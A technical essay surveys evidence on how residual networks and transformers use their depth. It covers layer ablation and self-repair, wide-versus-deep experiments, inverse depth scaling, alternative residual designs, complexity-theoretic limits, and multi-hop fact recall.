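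When an attention block is ablated, some other attention blocks contribute more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs normally reduce the logit of the leading token, and they reduce it less when an attention block stops promoting that token. The model was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, so self-repair can arise without deliberately removing components during training. McGrath and colleagues suggested that training may occasionally disable components and so favor models that can compensate, but they didn't test this. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair further in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024).

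Adjacent layers also counteract each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven model families, mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. The cosine similarity between consecutive layers' contributions was typically about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's contribution sometimes pointed in the removed direction instead, especially early in the model.

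The next layer cancelled changes in some directions almost completely and amplified changes in others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they haven't tested this directly. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so it isn't a simple consequence of the architecture.

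Cancellation and self-repair can give the same result in a deletion test. In cancellation, a later block always cancels the earlier block's contribution, so removing the earlier block doesn't change the output, as in the two-block example above. In self-repair, the later block acts only when the earlier one is missing, so the output is again unchanged, even though the earlier block produced the whole effect in the normal run. McGrath and colleagues found signs of both.

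In either case, the later block must respond to the earlier block's output, which requires a path through both. Tolerance of deletion is therefore weaker evidence for an ensemble of short paths, since in a language model some of that tolerance comes from later layers depending on earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues also found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so most of their influence must pass through at least one later block.

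### Shortening paths without removing layers

Running layers in parallel tests path length more directly than deleting them does. All the layers in a group still contribute, but they receive the same input, so none can use another's output. The model combines their outputs before continuing. If each layer counts as one step, four consecutive layers normally give 16 routes. Deleting one layer leaves eight routes, including one through all three remaining layers. Running the four in parallel leaves five routes, none of which goes through more than one layer.

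A model that still works after this change doesn't need long chains within the group. The earlier studies that Csordás and colleagues review found that models often still work, but again not on mathematics. Failure is harder to interpret, because the layers receive inputs unlike those in training. Even so, the contrast between tasks suggests that arithmetic needs some layers to build on the results of others, while many everyday predictions don't depend on much of that sequence.

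## Training shallow and deep networks for comparison

Researchers can train a shallow network from scratch to avoid giving layers unfamiliar inputs. If a deep residual network is an ensemble of shallow ones, a wide shallow network of the same size should be about as accurate. Extra layers should also help as extra ensemble members do, with each one improving the average a little less than the one before.

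### Wide networks against deep ones

Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested the first prediction on CIFAR-10. Each of their blocks adds the outputs of k functions that all read the same input:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ¹(yᵢ₋₁) + … + fᵢᵏ(yᵢ₋₁)

None of the k functions takes another's output as input, so raising k widens the network without lengthening any path. Two such networks, each with about 1.7 million parameters, were trained and compared with published results for 110-layer networks with about as many parameters.

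| Network | Blocks | Functions per block | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 layers, 2015 design | 54 | 1 | 6.61% |
| 110 layers, 2016 design | 54 | 1 | 6.37% |
| 14 layers | 6 | 10 | 6.42% |
| 8 layers | 3 | 23 | 7.37% |

Abdi and Nahavandi concluded that deep residual networks behave like ensembles of shallow ones. But no path in the 14-layer network goes through more than six blocks. In the one-number model of the gradient measurements, paths of six blocks or fewer carry only about 5% of the gradient in a 110-layer network. The longer paths, which carry the rest, are therefore not necessary to reach the 14-layer network's accuracy.

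The number of paths doesn't explain the result either. Abdi and Nahavandi counted every combination of functions as a path, but functions in the same block run side by side, so a path can only go through one of a block's ten functions or skip them all. The 14-layer network therefore has 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, paths. The 110-layer network has ten billion times as many.

In a second experiment, they trained both kinds of network themselves, five times each. The table gives median errors.

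| Parameters | One function per block | Four functions per block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million | 24 layers: 7.75% | 8 layers: 9.28% |
| 1.0 million | 68 layers: 6.27% | 20 layers: 6.31% |
| 1.7 million | 110 layers: 6.02% | 30 layers: 5.89% |

Extra width made up for lost depth only above about 20 layers. The 110-layer network also did better here than in the published results, so the 14-layer network's 6.42% may match it less closely than it first appears. Abdi and Nahavandi suggested that the range of useful path lengths grows more slowly than depth, but they didn't measure gradients along paths in any of these networks.

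Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, instead gave every block more channels. Their 16-layer network had six blocks, eight times the usual number of channels and 11.0 million parameters. Its error was 4.27% on CIFAR-10 and 20.43% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.92% and 22.71% for a thin 1,001-layer network with 333 blocks and 10.2 million parameters. A 40-layer wide network also beat the 1,001-layer one and trained eight times as fast.

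Depth mattered more on ImageNet. Zagoruyko and Komodakis described widened 18-layer and 34-layer networks of comparable size as similar in accuracy, but the deeper network was more accurate in each comparison. A 34-layer network with 86.0 million parameters had an error of 23.39%, while an 18-layer network with 101.8 million had an error of 24.06%. The advantage of depth disappeared beyond 50 layers. A widened 50-layer network had an error of 21.9%, and an ordinary 152-layer network, which was slightly smaller, had an error of 22.16%.

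Image models have improved a great deal since 2016, but these results are still valid as comparisons between networks of the same period.

### What equal accuracy can show

If a shallow network matches a deep one, the task doesn't require long paths, but the match is only weak evidence of how the deep network does the task. For example, the numbers from 1 to 100 can be summed with 99 additions in sequence, or in two steps by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. A deep network could likewise have learned a long procedure for a problem that also has a short solution.

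Two networks with an error of 6.4% each misclassify 640 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but these could be entirely different images. Comparing the networks' mistakes and predicted probabilities would be a better test of whether they compute similar things, though even networks that compute different things may share some mistakes, because some images are hard for any network.

The wide networks of Zagoruyko and Komodakis are a poor proxy for an ensemble. Each convolution combines all the channels it receives, so a block eight times as wide has 64 times as many weights, rather than the eight times that eight separate thin blocks would have. The design of Abdi and Nahavandi is closer to an ensemble, but it still trains its functions jointly.

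The failure of the 8-layer networks also does not show that deep networks rely on long paths. An 8-layer network has only three blocks, one per stage, and two of them must also change the resolution. It has no extra blocks to refine the features, which is a more specific handicap than a lack of long paths.

### Why averaging gives an error proportional to 1/n

The second prediction is more precise. Suppose n layers each estimate the same quantity t, and layer i's estimate is t + eᵢ. The errors eᵢ are independent and average to zero, with variance σ². If the network averages the estimates, its squared error is

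(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)² / n²

Expanding the square gives n terms eᵢ², which average σ² each, and n(n − 1) cross terms eᵢeⱼ, which average zero because the errors are independent. The expected squared error is therefore nσ²/n² = σ²/n.

The loss behaves the same way when the final state is close to the best one. It is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the state raises it in proportion to the square of that error. Doubling the number of layers should then halve the part of the loss that more layers can remove.

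The law survives some departures from independence. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected squared error is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The second part still falls as 1/n, while the first stays constant. Fitting a curve with a constant term would include the first part in the irreducible loss, so a good fit to 1/n doesn't show that the layers are nearly independent. Layers that respond to each other can also follow a 1/n law. If only neighbouring layers have correlated errors, with a correlation of −0.2, the squared error is about 0.6σ²/n. Patrawala and colleagues found a similar negative cosine between the contributions of consecutive layers, which they attributed to one layer correcting another.

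### Depth and loss in language models

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* contrasts this averaging with "compositional assembly", in which each layer builds a more abstract result from the previous layer's output. If networks worked this way, a deeper model would keep the early layers of a shallower one and add new kinds of computation on top, and simple tokens would stop changing early. A third possibility is "procedural assembly", in which the layers follow a smooth curve in small straight steps, and adding layers makes the steps smaller.

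The paper measures the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the middle layers each turned it by a similar small angle for 99.6% of tokens. The remaining tokens stopped changing early and were mostly the first ones in their documents. The average angle in the middle layers was smaller in deeper Pythia models, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. The first and last layers turned the stream by large angles in models of every depth.

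Growth of the residual stream explains part of this decline. If layers add independent outputs of equal size, the average angle is inversely proportional to the square root of depth, so doubling the layers would reduce it by 29%. The measured reduction was closer to half. This is evidence against strict compositional assembly, in which every layer does a distinct task. It is weaker evidence against composition in general, because a vector can keep turning after its prediction has settled. Gupta and colleagues found that easy words become readable many layers before hard ones, as expected under composition.

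To find out how much depth reduces the loss, the paper splits the loss into separate terms for width m, depth ℓ and the number of training tokens D:

L = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L₀

L₀ is the loss that no model can remove. The fit uses 203 measurements from the Chinchilla family, after excluding the 40 with the highest loss. It gives a depth exponent α_ℓ of 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when the first and last layers are not counted. The width exponent is 0.98 ± 0.08. If both exponents are 1, the best models should grow in width and depth together, and their loss should fall with the cube root of the number of parameters. The original Chinchilla study found an exponent of 0.34, close to 1/3.

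However, wider Chinchilla models also tend to be deeper, so the fit has to separate the effects of width and depth. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) provides a cleaner test by varying only depth. It reports the losses of ordinary transformers that all have a width of 512 and 30 billion training tokens. The last column shows the improvements that a 1/depth law would predict from the first improvement.

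| Layers | Validation loss | Improvement | Predicted by 1/depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.473 | | |
| 16 | 3.322 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| 32 | 3.179 | 0.143 | 0.076 |
| 64 | 3.056 | 0.124 | 0.038 |

The improvements shrink much more slowly than predicted, and match a depth exponent of only 0.1 to 0.2. The inverse law may still hold for larger models, since its derivation ignores interactions between width and depth, which could matter in models this narrow. But in these models, doubling the depth helped far more than doubling the size of an ensemble would.

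### Other routes to the same law

Even where the loss falls as 1/depth, averaging may not be the cause. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* examines this by training small "student" networks of 6 to 48 blocks to reproduce the outputs of a random "teacher" with 128 blocks.

When all the teacher's blocks had the same weights, its state followed a smooth curve. A student with ℓ layers should then make an error of about 1/ℓ² per layer. If these errors are independent, they add up to √ℓ/ℓ², and squaring this gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ³. The trained students approached this exponent of 3. When the teacher's blocks had independent weights, its state did not follow a smooth curve, and the exponent stayed close to 1, as averaging predicts.

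Giving each student block a more accurate way to take a step helped to tell the two cases apart, because it raised the exponent to about 4 with the smooth teacher but left it near 1 with the non-smooth one. The hidden states of students with the non-smooth teacher also resembled those of language models, with small, even turns and little correlation between neighbouring updates. The paper therefore attributes the inverse law to averaging.

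The toy models leave two gaps in this argument. One is that students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 early in training, and it stayed near 1 longest when the teacher's predictions were highly confident. Language models often have to learn confident predictions, so incomplete training could produce the same exponent in them.

The other gap is in what the teacher computes. Its independent blocks had outputs scaled down by the square root of depth. By the earlier calculation for random linear blocks, such a network has an average path length of about 1. The students may have learned to average because their target needed hardly any composition. If so, the experiment can't show what happens when a target does need it.

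Composition can also produce the law directly. Suppose a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of tokens need a chain of exactly k layers, so that half need one layer, a sixth need two and a twelfth need three. The fraction that need more than ℓ layers is then 1/(ℓ + 1). If a model with ℓ layers fails on exactly those tokens, and each failure adds the same amount to the loss, its excess loss falls almost exactly as 1/depth without any averaging. This distribution is invented, but it shows that the mechanism can't be identified from the shape of a loss curve. The paper acknowledges that it can't rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

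### Changing how layers combine their outputs

If layers act like ensemble members because the residual stream simply adds their outputs, combining those outputs differently might lead to more composition. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DepthBench* by training ten transformer designs with about 400 million parameters each. They varied the shape from 16 wide layers to 32 narrower ones, and extended three of the designs to 70 layers. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

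The table compares the standard pre-normalised design with two designs that replace its plain sum. Hyper-connections mix four residual streams, and full attention residuals mix the outputs of all earlier blocks. The last two columns cover pairs of layers in the final three quarters of the 32-layer models. The first of these columns gives the share of pairs in which skipping the earlier layer changed the later layer's contribution by more than 45%. The second gives the share in which swapping the two layers changed the loss by more than 15%.

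| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong skip effects | Strong swap effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

The standard design got worse as it became deeper and narrower, while the two alternatives kept improving up to 70 layers. The later layers in the alternatives also depended more on each other and on their order, as expected if the layers compose. The improvement extended to mathematics and science problems. The input scaling that Sun and colleagues proposed did not make depth consistently useful.

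The deeper models in this comparison used more computation, about 4.4 trillion operations per sequence at 70 layers versus 3.0 trillion at 16. This can't explain the contrast, because the standard design also used more computation at greater depth. It is less certain whether the contrast holds across model sizes. At 1.6 billion parameters, attention residuals still benefited from depth, but hyper-connections showed no clear improvement, perhaps because Wang and colleagues had not tuned them at that size.

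The results also show that deleting single layers reveals little about how much a model's layers depend on each other. On an easy science test, the model with hyper-connections tolerated losing most of its later layers, one at a time, about as well as the standard model did, even though its layers depended on each other much more.

Better use of depth doesn't necessarily mean longer paths. Attention residuals start training with equal weights on the embedding and all earlier outputs. If each block outputs a signal as large as its input, the initial average path length is given by the same sum as in an untrained image network with batch normalisation, which comes to 3.8 for 32 layers (64 blocks) and 4.5 for 70 layers. Longer paths would have to develop during training, and Wang and colleagues did not measure path length.

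A lower loss doesn't show that a model uses its depth better, either. *Hierarchical Residuals* widens the residual stream without widening the blocks, and its models had a lower loss than ordinary ones at every depth. In the smallest version, the advantage was 0.033 at 8 layers and 0.035 at 64, so the wider stream barely changed the benefit of extra layers.

Versions of the two successful designs modified to use fewer resources or be more stable lost much of their advantage. Block attention residuals, which Kimi K3 uses, save memory by mixing sums over groups of layers. In the 32-layer model, the first eight layers put almost no weight on each other's outputs and repeatedly took the embedding as input, so a quarter of the network was in effect running in parallel. The model performed best with 20 layers.

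Constrained hyper-connections keep training stable by making the mixing weights into and out of each stream sum to 1. Wang and colleagues found that this made the four streams nearly alike by the end of the network, so later blocks had fewer distinct routes to earlier results. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that each layer of a 28-layer model barely mixed the streams. Both findings can hold because slight mixing accumulates across layers. If each of 64 blocks replaces 5% of every stream with the average of all four, the differences between streams shrink to 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4% of their original size.

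Evidence from larger models is less direct. Chen and colleagues, who introduced attention residuals, trained a model with 48 billion parameters, three billion of them active for each token. Output sizes and gradients were more uniform across its layers than with the plain residual sum, and it did better on every task they tested. Uniform gradients show that training reaches all the layers, but they don't show that the layers build on each other.

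Attention residuals assign an explicit weight to each earlier output, so researchers could in principle calculate path lengths from a trained model's weights. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026), adding a preference for recent layers to an ordinary trained model produced weights that only reproduced that preference. By contrast, blocking specific routes did affect a model trained with block attention residuals from the start. A path length calculated from the weights alone would not distinguish these two cases.

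## Tasks that need many steps of composition

Deletion tests and training comparisons mostly average over many images or tokens. Some problems need several steps of computation, each using the result of the one before. A network that relied only on short paths should fail on the hardest of these problems, even if it did well on average.

### What extra depth can compute

Graph connectivity is a standard example. The task is to decide whether any route leads from one chosen point to another in a set of points joined by one-way links. Following a route one link at a time takes as many steps as the route has links.

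Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can do much better by doubling the length of the routes it knows about in every round. Let B_ℓ(i, j) mean that a route of at most 2^ℓ links leads from i to j. Then

B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) is true if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true for some point k.

In the chain A → B → C → D → E, the model starts with the single links. In round 1 it finds the routes from A to C and from C to E, and in round 2 it joins them into a route from A to E. Seven rounds are enough for any graph of 128 points, because the shortest route between two points has at most 127 links.

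Each round takes two layers, one to check every combination of i, k and j, and one to check whether any k worked. Another 17 layers prepare the input and one reads out the answer, so a graph of n points needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. A 32-layer model can therefore handle 128 points, and an 80-layer model about 2.1 billion. But the method also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. The larger figure shows that depth limits the method very little, but it isn't an estimate of what a real model could do. The proof also uses an idealised form of attention, and some of its attention heads attend to later tokens, which GPT-style models can't do.

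A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't solve connectivity with one-way links for graphs of every size. Earlier work showed that such transformers can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can count their inputs. Connectivity with one-way links is among the hardest problems in NL, a class of problems that need very little memory. If TC⁰ and NL differ, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it in general. Adding width is a poor substitute for adding layers, because a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input.

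This limits the short-path view. If paths of more than 20 blocks contributed nothing in networks of any depth, extra layers would in effect only widen the network. Assuming TC⁰ and NL differ, such networks would fail on large enough graphs.

### The assumption behind the separation

That assumption is a conjecture, and some related conjectures were refuted in 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow explained the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on his blog, Computational Complexity. Merrill and Sabharwal's argument doesn't use this hypothesis.

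Two other results are closer to the question but don't answer it. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reported an OpenAI proof that random choices add no power to computation with logarithmic memory. The proof compares two classes that both contain TC⁰, so it doesn't show whether either is larger than TC⁰. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

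None of these posts reports a proof that TC⁰ and NL differ, or that they are the same. Known methods were still far from a proof in March 2026, when *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved on a decade-old bound for circuits with only two layers of gates. Separating TC⁰ from NL would require ruling out circuits of every polynomial size and every fixed depth. The conjecture that they differ remains unresolved, although what happened to the exponential time hypothesis is a reason to be less confident in it. The other half of the result, that logarithmic depth is enough, doesn't depend on any conjecture.

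### Depth and width in trained transformers

A proof that a transformer can solve a problem doesn't show that training will find the solution. Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether it does by training transformers to combine a sequence of rearrangements. Each token represents one of 60 ways to rearrange five objects, and at every position the model must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as all the rearrangements so far. In theory, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for a sequence of n rearrangements.

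They trained models of different depths and widths on 100 million sequences, and recorded the last position at which each model was still at least 95% accurate. For models of width 512, the best results at each depth d fitted the line

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so doubling the length of the sequence took about five more layers. For six-layer models of width w, the fit was n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7. The table gives the lengths that these two lines predict.

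| Layers | Width | Shuffles tracked |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 30 |
| 12 | 512 | 55 |
| 24 | 512 | 313 |

Doubling the depth of the smallest model helped far more than doubling its width. The second line is based on only four widths, but if it held indefinitely, a six-layer model would need a width of about 7 × 10¹⁴ to track 313 shuffles. On CIFAR-10, however, wide networks with six blocks could match thin ones with dozens, so whether width can replace depth evidently depends on the task.

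Even on these tasks, models use far fewer layers than there are steps. A 24-layer model that tracks 313 shuffles can't apply them one per layer, so it presumably combines them in groups, as the theoretical method does.

### Reasoning about family relations

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models use more layers when a problem has more steps. It used CLUTRR, which generates short family stories. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. That story has two links, or hops. The main tests used 100 stories of each length from 2 to 10 hops, without distracting details.

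The answer is always one of 14 single-token words, such as "aunt" or "grandson", so the model must find it in one pass without writing out intermediate steps. This makes the test more controlled than the one Hu and colleagues ran, which averaged over many tokens and found about the same effective depth on easy and hard benchmarks.

One measure applies the logit lens to the last token and records the layer at which the correct relation ranks first. The other, causal patching, tracks how information moves between tokens. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "uncle", and kept only the cases where the model's answer also changed. They then restored the original state of one token at one layer and measured how far the original answer returned. If restoring the changed word at layer 10 still brings back the original answer, other tokens do not yet carry enough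 of that word's information to determine the answer. If restoring the last token brings it back, the information has already reached that token. The model moves and combines the information in the layers between these two stages.

In most small pretrained models, accuracy stayed low and began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models with about seven billion parameters, it rose several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% on ten-hop stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where it often predicted a blank instead of a relation. Curth and colleagues suspect a format mismatch. The model's last-layer accuracy therefore understates how many links it can combine.

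Patching gave weaker evidence. In longer stories, information left the changed word at an earlier layer. In stories about siblings, it also reached the last token at an earlier layer, so the model may have shifted the work to earlier layers without using more of them. In stories with a greater variety of relations, information left the changed word earlier but did not reach the last token earlier, which suggests that the model used a wider range of layers.

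Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. In one version, they used LoRA to train small additions to the weights of the attention blocks only. In the other, they trained all the model's weights.

| | Pretrained | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the answer appears | Later for long stories in some larger models | Similar for all lengths | Later for long stories |
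| Layers that combine information | Somewhat more for long stories | More for long stories | More for long stories, and more overall |
| Stories of 11–15 hops | – | As accurate as on shorter ones | Less accurate |
| GPT-2 Large's perplexity on ordinary text | 15.6 | 15.7 | Over 1,000 |

Full fine-tuning destroyed the model's general language ability, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. But it also let the model start combining relations in its earliest layers, which normally assemble words from tokens. An ordinary language model may use little of its depth on a hard problem partly because it needs its earliest layers for other work.

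The patching results also showed that fine-tuned models combine relations as they appear in the story, before reaching the question. Information about early relations passed through the tokens of later family members on its way to the answer, especially after full fine-tuning. This chain of composition spans both layers and token positions.

But a ten-hop story may take fewer than ten steps. Adding a sibling to the chain usually leaves the answer unchanged, and the family trees have only three generations, so long stories may allow shortcuts. A model could also combine neighbouring relations in pairs, as in the graph method. Two hops would then take one round, and ten hops would take four. Even a model that used every link might therefore need only a few more layers for the longest stories, which would make the effect hard to detect.

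### Recalling one fact to find another

Individual steps are easier to locate in two-step recall. To complete "The author of *Emma* was born in", a model that hasn't memorised the answer must identify Jane Austen before it can recall her birthplace. Austen is the bridge entity, the answer to the first step and the starting point of the second.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts with random answers, so it couldn't get the second hop from general knowledge. The training data included every fact on its own, plus some two-hop questions that combined only facts from a "practised" group.

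After long training, the model answered new combinations of practised facts perfectly. It later improved on questions where only the second fact was practised. When the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model had learned both facts.

The logit lens showed that by about layer 5 the bridge entity was readable at the token for the first relation. After that, the final answer began to emerge at the token for the second relation. To check that the model used this intermediate result, Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer-5 state with one from a different fact that had the same answer. As training went on, the model gave the right final answer after the swap more often, and it got better at new two-hop questions over the same period. Replacing the state with random noise hurt performance the most, so the second hop did depend on the first.

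The failures occurred because the model had learned to retrieve some facts only in its lower layers. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear map could reproduce that conversion almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to retrieve the second fact, and they had been trained to do this for only some of the facts.

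Training the upper layers further on the missing facts improved the results substantially. Applying the same four layers twice worked on every kind of question, because the second hop could then use whatever the model had learned for the first. This network still applies eight layers in sequence, so the original failures were not due to a lack of depth, and a model with a long enough path may still be unable to use it.

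In pretrained models, the first hop can also finish too late. *Back Attention* (2025) finds that the last twelve layers of a language model (20 to 31) hold the knowledge that links an entity and a relation to the next entity. On two-hop questions that the model got wrong, it extracted the information about the bridge entity only at layer 28, which left four layers for the second lookup, and it tended to answer with the bridge entity.

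Vision-language models can have a similar problem. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compares three LLaVA models with the language models they are built on. The language models use early MLPs to recall facts about an entity named in text, but the LLaVA models don't use these MLPs when the entity appears in a picture. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recall facts by a similar route for names and pictures, so better training or design can avoid the problem.

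*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested whether a better intermediate result would help Qwen2.5-7B answer two-hop questions, which asked where a work's author died. When the model was asked directly who wrote a work, the author was among its top ten tokens at layer 26 in 78% of cases. At the corresponding point in a two-hop question, the author was among the top ten in at most 0.1% of cases at any layer from 8 to 26. Replacing the state at layer 8 with the one the model forms when it reads the author's name raised two-hop accuracy from 27% to 39%. Getting the right input early enough can therefore improve the second hop, but most questions still failed, so the first hop is not the only obstacle.

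Much larger models have the same weakness when they can't write out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on chains of facts they knew individually. Relying on memory, they correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi answered 29% correctly and the other two did no better than chance. Facts in the prompt may be easier to combine because attention can retrieve them at many layers, whereas a remembered fact must be available in the layers after the first hop.

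Training seems to develop this skill slowly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model is given text saying that one person was born in the same year as another and must give the year directly. Most models did little better than guessing. An advantage appeared only in the largest runs, with eight billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text mostly removed it.

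Pretrained models may not take the hops strictly in order, either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that they recall many related facts in parallel, across layers and tokens, and then extract the one that fits. Facts from later hops can make earlier ones easier to recall, and vice versa. If so, a correct answer to a two-hop question would be weaker evidence for a long path, because the model might have reached it through several short associations. That explanation is much less likely in Zhang and colleagues' experiment because its facts were random.

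### How averages can hide long paths

Suppose that 2% of tokens need a long path, and that the model gives the correct token a probability of 90% in these cases. Removing the long paths lowers this to 10% and leaves the other 98% of tokens unaffected. The loss on the affected tokens rises by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average rises by only

0.02 × 2.2 = 0.044

If the average loss was 2.00 before, it is now 2.04. The loss would rise by the same amount if the probability of each correct token fell by about 4%. You can't tell from the average whether the model has become slightly worse at everything or can no longer do a particular kind of reasoning.

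The damage from removing long paths is much clearer on a task that depends on the rare tokens. Suppose a 200-token solution contains four such tokens, the model gets all the others right, and any mistake makes the solution wrong. If accuracy on each of the four falls from 90% to 10%, the chance of a correct solution falls from 0.9⁴, or 66%, to 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Pruning language models similarly hurts their performance on competition mathematics more than on multiple-choice exams, though pruning removes short paths as well as long ones.

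Average path length can also hide rare tokens with long paths. If 98% of tokens have an effective path length of 5 blocks and 2% have one of 40, the average is 5.7, close to the typical token's length. Measuring the change in loss separately for each token would reveal the rare ones. Csordás and colleagues came closer to this by recording the largest effect of a skipped layer over all tokens.

The 2% figure is invented, so it doesn't show how common such tokens are in real text. Conversely, a test made up entirely of multi-hop questions would exaggerate how much ordinary predictions depend on long paths.

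### Many steps can fit into few layers

Even if some tasks need composition, they may not need long paths, which would be consistent with the short-path view. The graph method covers a route of 127 links in 14 layers, not counting preparation and readout. Zhang and colleagues' looped model answers two-hop questions with two passes through four layers. Curth and colleagues found that LoRA models solved stories of every length at similar depths and performed better on unfamiliar lengths than fully fine-tuned models, which used more layers. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had no spare depth for longer stories.

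But a single reasoning step can also take many layers. In the model that *Back Attention* examines, recalling one fact involves two stages, one in layers 7 to 20 and the other in layers 20 to 31. Two such steps in a row would need almost 50 layers if they couldn't overlap, but the model has only 32. Estimating path length from the number of hops in a question is therefore unreliable, since the estimate can be too high or too low.

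Written reasoning complicates the count further, because a model that writes down the bridge entity can read it back as a new token at the first layer and doesn't have to fit both hops into one pass. The whole calculation can be very long even if each token uses only short paths. Depth within a pass would still help. *Physics of Language Models* points out that combining two hops in each written step, instead of one, could in principle double the depth of reasoning for a text of the same length.
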